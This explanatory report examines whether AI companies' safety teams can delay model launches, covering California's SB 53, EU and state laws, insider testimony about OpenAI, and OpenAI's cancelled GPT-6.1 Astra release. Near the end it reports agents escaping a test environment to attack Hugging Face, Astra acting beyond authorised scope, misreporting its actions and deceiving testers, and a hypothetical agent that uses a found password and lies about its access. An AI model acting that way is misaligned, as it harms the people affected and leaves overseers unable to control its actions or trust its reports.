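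The British government said on 12 October that the institute would again receive models before release, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said its scientists were "now conducting rigorous evaluations" of Gemini 4 Argon and other recent models, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Google opened Argon to everyone the next day. The institute may already have sent Google its most important findings, but any later findings could not have influenced the release.

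Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, goes further than METR, which advises testing before widespread internal use. He argues that a capable model with bad aims would already do harm during training or internal tests, so outsiders should examine it then. If companies agreed, the number of days evaluators get before launch would become a poorer measure of outside scrutiny, because an evaluator who had worked on a model throughout its training might need only a day with the final version.

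## What the law makes companies disclose

California requires the largest AI developers to disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators helped assess a new model, but not when the evaluators got the model or reported back. Companies there publish those dates by choice. Lawmakers have made developers publish more about the dangers of their models, but companies can still withhold most facts about a launch decision, generally including who wanted to stop the launch and what happened to the objection.

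### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used for any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

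SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of the dangers the law lists, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage. Most of SB 53 would have no bearing on a safety team's decision to hold back a chatbot because it gave teenagers dangerous medical advice, though that would be a good reason.

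A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy" a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must also cover internal governance, the use of outside assessors and the risks of internal use. But the company doesn't have to name the person who decides, or give anyone the power to block a launch. A company whose chief executive reads the test results and then decides alone could comply by describing that process. After making a material change to its framework, a company has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

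A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report gives the release date, the intended uses, any general restrictions and basic details such as the languages the model supports. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the involvement of third-party evaluators and the other steps they took to follow their framework. A system card with this information can serve as the report. Because the law requires these companies to publish a report by launch day, a system card is even weaker evidence that the safety team has any power.

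Under SB 53, "deploy" means giving a model to any third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Sending a checkpoint to METR for evaluation doesn't count, nor does using the model internally. But a company that lets 50 partners use a model for their own work has deployed it and must publish the report by then, perhaps months before general release. If the company cancels a model before any customer uses it, it doesn't have to publish a report.

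Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, either quarterly or on another reasonable schedule they set. The office might learn from them that staff are using a model the company hasn't launched, and what dangers the company sees in it, but the company doesn't have to explain why it hasn't launched the model. The public can't obtain the summaries because the law exempts them from public records requests.

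Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. These include deaths or injuries caused by losing control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A safety team's refusal to approve a launch does not count as a critical safety incident.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, and large developers may not mislead people about whether they follow their framework. This gives outsiders some reason to believe a company that says it held back a model for safety. In the invented case of the company that was short of chips but announced its safety team's concerns, California could argue that the announcement was misleading even though every sentence in it was true. The company would have a defence if it made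 the announcement in good faith and the announcement was reasonable in the circumstances.

In the made-up example of 100 companies, 24 with a real veto and 18 without one announced a safety delay, so an announcement raised the chance that a company had a real veto from 40% to 57%. If nine of the 18 had used safety as an excuse, and the threat of a penalty would have stopped all nine from announcing a safety delay, an announcement would raise the chance to about 73%. But a company will fear the penalty only if it thinks somebody could discover the real reason for its delay, and the schedules and emails that would reveal it are private.

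| Duty under SB 53 | Who receives the information | Would it reveal a blocked launch? | Would it reveal who blocked it? | Would it reveal an overruled objection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The public | No | No, though it may name who has the power | No |
| Transparency report | The public | No | No | Only if the company volunteers it |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Only if the company mentions it | Only if the company mentions it | Only if the company mentions it |
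| Incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | No | No | No |
| Protected reports by employees | Attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |

### What safety staff may report

SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include most of a safety team. A developer may not punish these employees for reporting a concern to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior, or use a contract to prevent such a report. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk.

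The law protects staff least well when they are overruled after asking for more time. Suppose a safety team advises against a launch because it hasn't finished its biology tests, and the chief executive launches anyway. If the company's framework lets executives reject the advice, as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does, overruling the team doesn't by itself break the framework. An employee who reported the launch would have to present it as a specific danger, which is hard to do when the tests are unfinished. The employee would have a much stronger case if the tests had already found that the model could guide a novice through making a weapon.

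Large developers must also give these employees a way to raise concerns anonymously. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must also share the concerns and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee accuses. Through these reports, a board could learn of an objection that the chief executive had not mentioned, though perhaps weeks after the launch.

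An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that their report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action without the report. This demanding standard should make companies cautious about dismissing a member of the safety team soon after a report.

The protection doesn't cover going to a newspaper. It also covers only employees, so the contractors who spent 100 hours and 16 hours attacking Claude Opus 5's safeguards probably wouldn't be protected. Employees in other jobs have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

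Only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaches of the disclosure rules, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. The maximum is $1 million per violation. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that this does little to deter a company like OpenAI, then valued at $730 billion. The fine is small compared with the revenue from launching a flagship model a month early. A public finding that a company had broken its own safety rules might hurt it more than the fine, because it could lose customers and recruits.

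### The European Union, New York, Illinois and Washington

European rules come closest to requiring companies to explain their launch decisions. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Before putting each model on the European market, a signatory gives the European Commission's AI Office a report that has to explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and how it decided to go ahead, including whether outsiders' advice informed the decision.

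The AI Office could learn from an honest account of that decision that executives had overruled the safety team. But a company could describe its procedure accurately and leave out the disagreement. The public gets at most a summary, which the Code calls for only where it is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

The AI Office can require companies to disclose more than they volunteer. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Commission can also demand any documents it needs to check compliance. If it suspected that a company had ignored its safety team, it could arguably ask for the team's written recommendation.

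New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles California's law. Developers will have to publish safety frameworks, follow them, and report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Neither the framework duty nor the reporting duty would require them to disclose a blocked launch.

Illinois SB 315 will require independent audits from 2028. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*. The final law has no such requirement. California's September 2026 laws on AI auditors may make audits more trustworthy, but that won't help the public much if companies can keep the findings private.

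Auditors with access to internal files could see a recommendation against a launch and what executives did about it. Whether they would report this depends on what they are required to check. If the framework lets executives make the final decision, an auditor could find that executives rejected the safety team's advice and still conclude, correctly, that the company complied. Gallagher makes a related objection to the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote for SB 53. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it, because it sets out levels of risk without binding the company to particular safeguards.

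Compliance with the US executive order of June 2026 is voluntary, but the order could help officials notice a delayed launch, which none of the state laws would. A company that hands over a model 30 days before general release tells officials roughly when it plans to launch. If the model came out three months later, they would know the date had slipped and could ask why.

They are unlikely to tell the public. The order divides the testing among several security agencies, including the National Security Agency, rather than giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation the central role. Days after the order, administration officials reportedly told the center to stop publishing its model evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety.

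### What companies can keep from the public

None of these laws requires a company to publish its planned launch date, whether it missed that date, or why. The company also doesn't have to publish its safety team's recommendation, the name of the person who made the final decision, or any objection that person overruled. If it cancels a model before any customer has used it, it doesn't have to tell the public that the model existed.

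Regulators may learn some of this, but little of it will reach the public through them. California's Office of Emergency Services must restrict the internal-use summaries to staff who specifically need to see them. Employees' reports to the attorney general are also exempt from public records requests. From January 2027 the attorney general will publish an anonymised, aggregated annual report on them. It might show that safety staff made four complaints in a year, but not which companies they worked for or whether any of the complaints concerned a launch.

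The California Legislature's reason for this secrecy is that the reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold a description of how a model helped someone make a pathogen, but a much weaker one for withholding the fact that a safety team objected to a launch on 3 May.

Companies may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the original for five years. These rules help an investigator only if the company included the information in the original document, so a recommendation left out of a system card would leave no redaction to ask about.

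### The Midas Project's allegations

Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that compares what AI companies promise with what they release. The group's most important complaint under SB 53 concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI launched in February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect. The model was the first OpenAI treated as High risk in cybersecurity.

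The Midas Project said that this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, such as by deceiving people or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the launch. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the framework required those safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability, based on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure it.

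The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped measures of how well models complete tasks on their own, so OpenAI could not prove that the new one fell short. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the launch. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, read the documents and found no ambiguity. Gallagher reports that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

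The critics are more convincing about timing. A company that thinks its rule is unclear can easily rewrite it before a launch, but an interpretation first published on launch day is hard to distinguish from an excuse. But OpenAI defended itself by disclosing what its advisory group had concluded on a specific question, a disclosure SB 53 would not have required. If OpenAI's account is accurate, the group agreed with the company that the extra safeguards were unnecessary, so executives did not overrule their advisers.

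Google's case depends on what counts as a new model. On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that reasons at length, and the new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google had promised to run new evaluations when an update materially improved performance. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the earlier evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that Google had run further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project suspects that the new Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

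If that is right, Google gave users a new frontier model for seven days without its own model card. SB 53 requires a transparency report for a "substantially modified" model, but leaves developers to describe in their frameworks how they decide whether a model qualifies. Google could therefore dispute that a report was due even if everyone agreed on the facts.

The complaint against xAI is the simplest, because it concerns the company's old limit on the MASK test. A week after publishing its August 2025 framework, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, above the limit of 50%. xAI answered that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater when a model carries out tasks by itself. Either way, the launch came months before SB 53 took effect, so California could not have penalised it under that law.

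The Midas Project campaigns for stricter rules. Its allegations are not findings by a court or regulator, but they rest largely on documents and scores that anyone can check. OpenAI and xAI mainly disputed what their rules meant, and Google disputed which model it had released. None of the three companies, in its response, gave an example of a safety team stopping or delaying a launch.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

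When Nolan asked about GPT-5.3-Codex in February, the California attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. By early December, neither California nor the EU had announced a fine for breaking the rules described here.

A security incident drew much more official attention than any launch. In July 2026 agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote to OpenAI in August, complaining that it had failed to confirm that its test environment was really isolated. Adevărul's *Procurorul General al Californiei deschide o nouă anchetă* reports that fifteen states joined Iowa's request for explanations and that the US Federal Trade Commission is investigating the whole industry.

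California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of OpenAI in September and served the company with a subpoena around the end of the month (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November he sued under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*). The unfair competition law covers "unlawful" practices, so the state could argue that a breach of SB 53 was one of them.

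The attack would have been a difficult first case under SB 53 alone. There were no reported deaths or injuries, so it would probably count as a critical safety incident only if it qualified as deception that materially increased catastrophic risk.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* nevertheless accuses OpenAI of something close to an SB 53 violation. It alleges that the company broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. If the case proceeds, the state may obtain internal messages showing whether safety staff objected to the tests. Those messages would be evidence about the staff's influence over research, and only indirectly about their influence over launches.

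The investigation also suggests that a regulator may see little even when it asks. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI did tell the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but these incidents varied in seriousness and the figure is not a count of confirmed attacks. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab had found. No court has ruled on the allegations.

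The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. Some requests concerned model security, monitoring after release and independent outside evaluation. Others, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright and training data. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

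In October Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for digital technology, confirmed that the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. She acknowledged that companies' warnings about their own models might be partly marketing, but said that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

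*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act reaches. Some argue that it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told journalists that the EU would not apply the rules during testing but would apply them if a model escaped and affected the European market, as in the Hugging Face attack. Even under the official's broader reading, a company that cancelled a dangerous model during testing would not have to explain the decision to the AI Office, as long as the model had not escaped.

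## What insiders have said

When no law requires a company to explain why it cancelled a model or rushed one out, outsiders may learn the reason only from someone who worked there. Most insiders' public accounts concern OpenAI, whose staff have resigned in groups, talked to reporters and, in 2026, testified in court. This is poor evidence that OpenAI's reviews were worse than its rivals', because staff at a company with worse reviews may have kept quiet.

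### What makes an account stronger or weaker

An insider's account is more useful if the person saw the events and says which launch they concerned. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling far more capable AI, resigned days after the company launched GPT-4o in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Leike was senior enough to know whether this was true, but he named no launch, so nobody can check his remark against a particular decision. William Saunders, a former OpenAI research engineer, complained that safety work was rushed to meet shipping dates. He had left in February, so he can't have seen the final tests of GPT-4o.

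Sworn witnesses risk prosecution if they lie, but an oath doesn't improve their memory of events from three years earlier, and in court they mostly answer the questions that lawyers choose to ask. Anonymous sources face no such risk, and readers can't judge their motives or how they know what they claim, but anonymity may be the only safe way for current employees to speak. Documents written at the time are usually better evidence than sworn testimony or anonymous accounts.

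A company wants to look careful and a dismissed employee may want to look wronged, so statements that go against the speaker's own interests deserve extra weight. Markov, one of the former OpenAI employees who filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, told Fortune (2025) that a large share of his savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose if Musk won. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, said he gave up his equity so that he could criticise OpenAI after leaving. Neither is likely to be speaking for money, though both could still be wrong.

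### GPT-4o's week of testing

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic dangers into one week to meet a May launch date set by its leaders. Three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry, according to the Sun Journal's version of the report, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." Before the testing began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party.

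These sources were anonymous because they feared retaliation, and readers can't tell whether any of them ran the tests. But a representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which was responsible for the tests, confirmed that they took one week. He said this was enough time to complete them, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and the team was rethinking its approach. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners" but recognised that the launch had been stressful, and said it would allow more time in future. The critics and the company disagree about whether a week was enough, but there is little reason to doubt that the tests took a week, since both say so and the fact embarrasses the company.

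OpenAI had done some of the work before that week. Outside testers had been examining earlier versions since March, and the preparedness team rehearsed its tests in the weeks before launch. It also spent hundreds of thousands of dollars to have human evaluators in several cities ready to start when the model arrived. This preparation makes it more believable that the team could finish in a week.

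However, the team warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the test results. Quick tests are also better at finding dangers that testers already expect than ones they don't. Testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only two months into testing, according to a Financial Times source cited in Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*.

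The party is weaker evidence than it sounds, because even the unhappy employees expected GPT-4o to pass. A company whose safety team had a veto might also plan a party in that situation.

The representative said that in April he had agreed on a "fallback plan" with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. By his account, a bad result could therefore have changed which model OpenAI launched in May, but presumably would not have delayed the launch, since the plan did not give the team that power.

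### What OpenAI's directors heard about safety reviews

OpenAI and Microsoft, its investor and commercial partner, also established the process for a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. According to Microsoft, they defined levels of ability that would trigger a review before a model's first release or later deployment, and they had reviewed several models this way, including GPT-4. This board was separate from OpenAI's board of directors.

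The directors may have received wrong information about the safety board's decisions. In the winter of 2022, chief executive Sam Altman told them that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director who later voted to remove him, learned that it had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports this in its summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey that drew on insider accounts.

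Critics cite the episode as evidence against Altman, but it is also some of the better evidence that the safety board did its job. If Toner is right, the board had not approved two of the three enhancements, so it did not approve everything it received. It may have rejected those two or not yet reviewed them. Outsiders would need to know whether OpenAI released them anyway to tell whether the board's approval mattered.

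Hagey also writes that Altman failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. The test ran in Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and its problems were visible by November 2022, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. Few people outside India noticed until Microsoft launched the chatbot more widely in February 2023.

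In April 2026 the New Yorker added details from people who had been at OpenAI. *OpenAI #16*, by thezvi, quotes some of these details. An employee took another director, Tasha McCauley, aside as she left a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had not mentioned it in many hours of briefing. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at the company, said the breach was "kind of completely ignored".

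It is well established that the test took place. According to Madhyamam, Microsoft first told the New York Times that the tests in India had not used GPT-4, and later confirmed that they had. The evidence that the review was missing comes mostly from people at OpenAI, but it includes a named researcher, a former director's account and court testimony.

It is less clear who at OpenAI knew about the test, and when. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI had advised Microsoft against it, but also that OpenAI's leadership didn't know about it at the time. Both could be true if only some staff knew. This matters because Altman could not have told the directors about a test he didn't know about. Hagey and the New Yorker imply that he did know.

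Microsoft also seems to have overridden a warning about the wider launch. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses* describes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI told Microsoft the chatbot gave "inaccurate or bizarre" answers. Microsoft released it anyway, and OpenAI apparently could not prevent this.

### Sworn testimony in *Musk v. OpenAI*

Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued the company in 2024, claiming it had abandoned its charitable mission. The trial began in April 2026 in Oakland, California. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers warned the lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. So the jury did not have to decide whether OpenAI had properly reviewed any particular model, but several witnesses still described safety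 reviews under oath.

The most important testimony came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former CTO. She said in a recorded deposition that Sam Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). The model was GPT-4 Turbo, according to a New Yorker account cited in *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*.

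Murati testified under oath and under her own name about a conversation she took part in. She has reasons to be hostile to Altman, since she founded a rival company and testified that he undermined her as technology chief. But she wanted him to remain chief executive in 2023 and pressed the directors to justify removing him, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). That makes it harder to dismiss her as a long-standing enemy. Jason Kwon, who headed the legal department at the time, could confirm or contradict her account of its advice.

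If Murati is right, Altman misdescribed the legal advice, but that does not show that GPT-4 Turbo skipped its review. Her answer also suggests that the review was a real obstacle, because an executive would have little reason to cite lawyers to skip a step that everyone considered optional.

TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that Rosemary Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before the safety board had evaluated it. She did not think the model itself posed a huge risk, but she wanted the company to set strong precedents for more powerful ones. OpenAI's lawyers got her to concede that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's xAI. Campbell was not neutral, since she had joined Markov in the earlier brief, but her concessions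 make her testimony easier to believe.

Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT without any communication with the board. She would have known this first-hand, but she works for Neuralink, another of Musk's companies, and is the mother of four of his children, so her account needs support from someone without such ties. Her testimony is also about whether the directors knew of the launch, not whether the safety team had approved it.

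Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati, Toner and others to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it. Neither side had much reason to ask about reviews that had gone well.

Written records could settle more than the witnesses' accounts did. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who was then a director, compiled about 70 pages of internal messages about Altman and another executive. He sent them to fellow directors as disappearing messages, and the public can't read the full set. Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI to found its competitor Anthropic, also kept notes. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the New Yorker as saying that the documents together describe "an accumulation of alleged deceptions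 and manipulations". The magazine found no single decisive piece of evidence in either collection.

OpenAI missed a chance to collect better evidence in the investigation of Altman's removal that followed his return in 2023. Transformer cites Washington Post reporting that employees had no way to give the investigators information confidentially, and thezvi notes that the investigation never produced a published report.

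### The researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three researchers who worked on safety and on making its models follow human intentions. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, had worked on the investigation of July's attack on Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, two safety research groups that OpenAI had let examine its internal records. The third, Jasmine Wang, had argued for slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work could catch up.

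Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026). He believes he was really dismissed for spending months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said that in his exit call the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. Wang said OpenAI told her she was dismissed because she had access to an executive's inbox. By her account, she had once needed that access for work and couldn't get IT to remove it.

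OpenAI said that all three fired employees had more than once broken clear rules on sensitive information, and that their misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared a memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

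Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak could have broken a rule while doing his job, and OpenAI could have enforced that rule more strictly against someone it found troublesome. Some of the details should be easy to check. If Wang asked the IT department to remove her access, there should be a dated request. If OpenAI investigated the three as it says, it should have a file showing what each of them disclosed and to whom. OpenAI may have legal reasons not to publish the file, but it could let an independent lawyer read it and report whether it supports the dismissals. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi sides mainly with the researchers because of OpenAI's record, but accepts that the company might have good reasons it can't easily share.

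None of the three claims that OpenAI overruled its safety team on a launch, and OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra at about the same time. A company can hold back an unsafe model and still punish employees who speak to outsiders, so the dismissals are weak evidence about whether safety staff can delay launches.

The dismissals matter more for how outsiders should interpret silence from staff. Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders "could be next". If her former colleagues believe her, they will say less, whatever the real reason for the dismissals. California's whistleblower law would not obviously protect them if they talked to an evaluator such as METR. In a letter to OpenAI's leadership, the three asked the company to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI said it strongly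 agreed with the letter's recommendations.

The letter also asked OpenAI to keep its September promise to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Balesni later wrote that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why they had to when Altman had already promised it. When OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors in November, all three researchers said the terms fell short of that promise, according to thezvi. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, who "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the relationships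 over time.

This part of the dispute matters most for learning about launch decisions. An evaluator can't tell from test results alone whether anyone objected to a launch. Interviewing the people who objected lets the evaluator compare their accounts with the company's.

### Why accounts of successful reviews are rare

There is less public evidence that a safety review changed a launch. Toner's account implies that the safety board withheld approval from two GPT-4 enhancements, at least for a time. The preparedness representative described the fallback plan, and Held said OpenAI had initially held back some of GPT-4o's multimedia features to continue its safety work. None of these is a first-hand account of safety staff stopping a launch that executives wanted.

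Insider accounts of successful reviews would be rare even if such reviews were common, because an employee would usually have to reveal an unreleased product, a test result or a disagreement among executives, all of which are normally confidential. The preparedness representative asked for anonymity even though he was defending the company. In June 2024 current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to exempt staff from confidentiality agreements so that they could warn regulators and the public. The letter was about warnings, and an employee who saw a review succeed has much less reason to take a legal risk by describing it.

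Staff who lose an argument over a launch are more likely to resign and talk about it than those who trust the process, who may also not want to embarrass a colleague who pushed for an earlier launch. Reporters usually prefer a story about a company that ignored its safety team to one about a model that launched three weeks late after engineers fixed it.

Suppose a company's safety reviews work in 90 of 100 launches and fail in 10. If insiders speak publicly about three of the failures and one of the successes, three quarters of the public accounts will describe a failure, although only a tenth of the reviews failed. The number of complaints is therefore a poor guide to how often reviews fail, but each complaint can still be good evidence about the launch it describes.

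### Two accounts against the four-part test

The table applies the test to the account of the skipped review in India and to OpenAI's claim that safety work kept features out of GPT-4o.

| Part of the claim | Bing test in India | GPT-4o's multimedia features |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Microsoft had announced none | OpenAI launched the main model in May 2024, but Held gave no planned date for the features |
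| Slip | None, since the test went ahead | The features came later than the model, perhaps as planned |
| Reason | OpenAI reportedly advised against the test | Safety work, according to OpenAI |
| Decision | Microsoft went ahead without the safety board's approval | Held did not say who made it |

The Indian test shows that, at least once, Microsoft could give users access to a model without approval from the safety board created to review models first. The test was not a delay, and the board may never have had the chance to refuse. Microsoft's conduct is also only indirect evidence of whether OpenAI's own executives could have done the same. The release of GPT-4 Turbo would be better evidence of that, if records show whether the board reviewed the model beforehand.

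OpenAI's account of GPT-4o meets only one part of the test, the reason, and the only evidence for that is the company's own statement. The features may have been unfinished, or OpenAI may always have planned to release them later. A launch plan from April 2024 that listed them for May would show that they were delayed. The best witness to the decision would be a product manager who argued for launching the features in May and lost, because that person would have little reason to exaggerate the safety team's power.

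## Delays that companies announced in 2026

No insider has given a first-hand account of safety staff stopping a launch that executives wanted. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic themselves described events that came closer to this. The best documented is OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October, but cancelled the release. The Wall Street Journal first reported the cancellation. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the paper on the record that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within what users had authorised or on telling them what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

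In OpenAI's tests, the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission, and it used external tools when that was unsafe, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. It also misreported its actions, and OpenAI judged it more deceptive than its predecessor. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Jain linked the problem to OpenAI's success in reducing what it calls "model laziness", in which a model stops before finishing a hard task. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

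These safety findings are also complaints about a product. Suppose a shop asks an agent to update the prices on its website. The agent has no password, so it uses one it finds in an employee's notes, changes the prices and reports that it had access all along. A safety team would object because the agent broke into the website and hid it, and a sales manager would object because the shop will cancel its subscription. If both wanted to hold the model back, the safety team didn't have to overrule anyone.

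The evidence for the planned date is decent. Outsiders learned of the October plan only from the story about its cancellation, so they could not have checked it beforehand. But OpenAI confirmed the cancellation the same day, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, and does not appear to have disputed the month.

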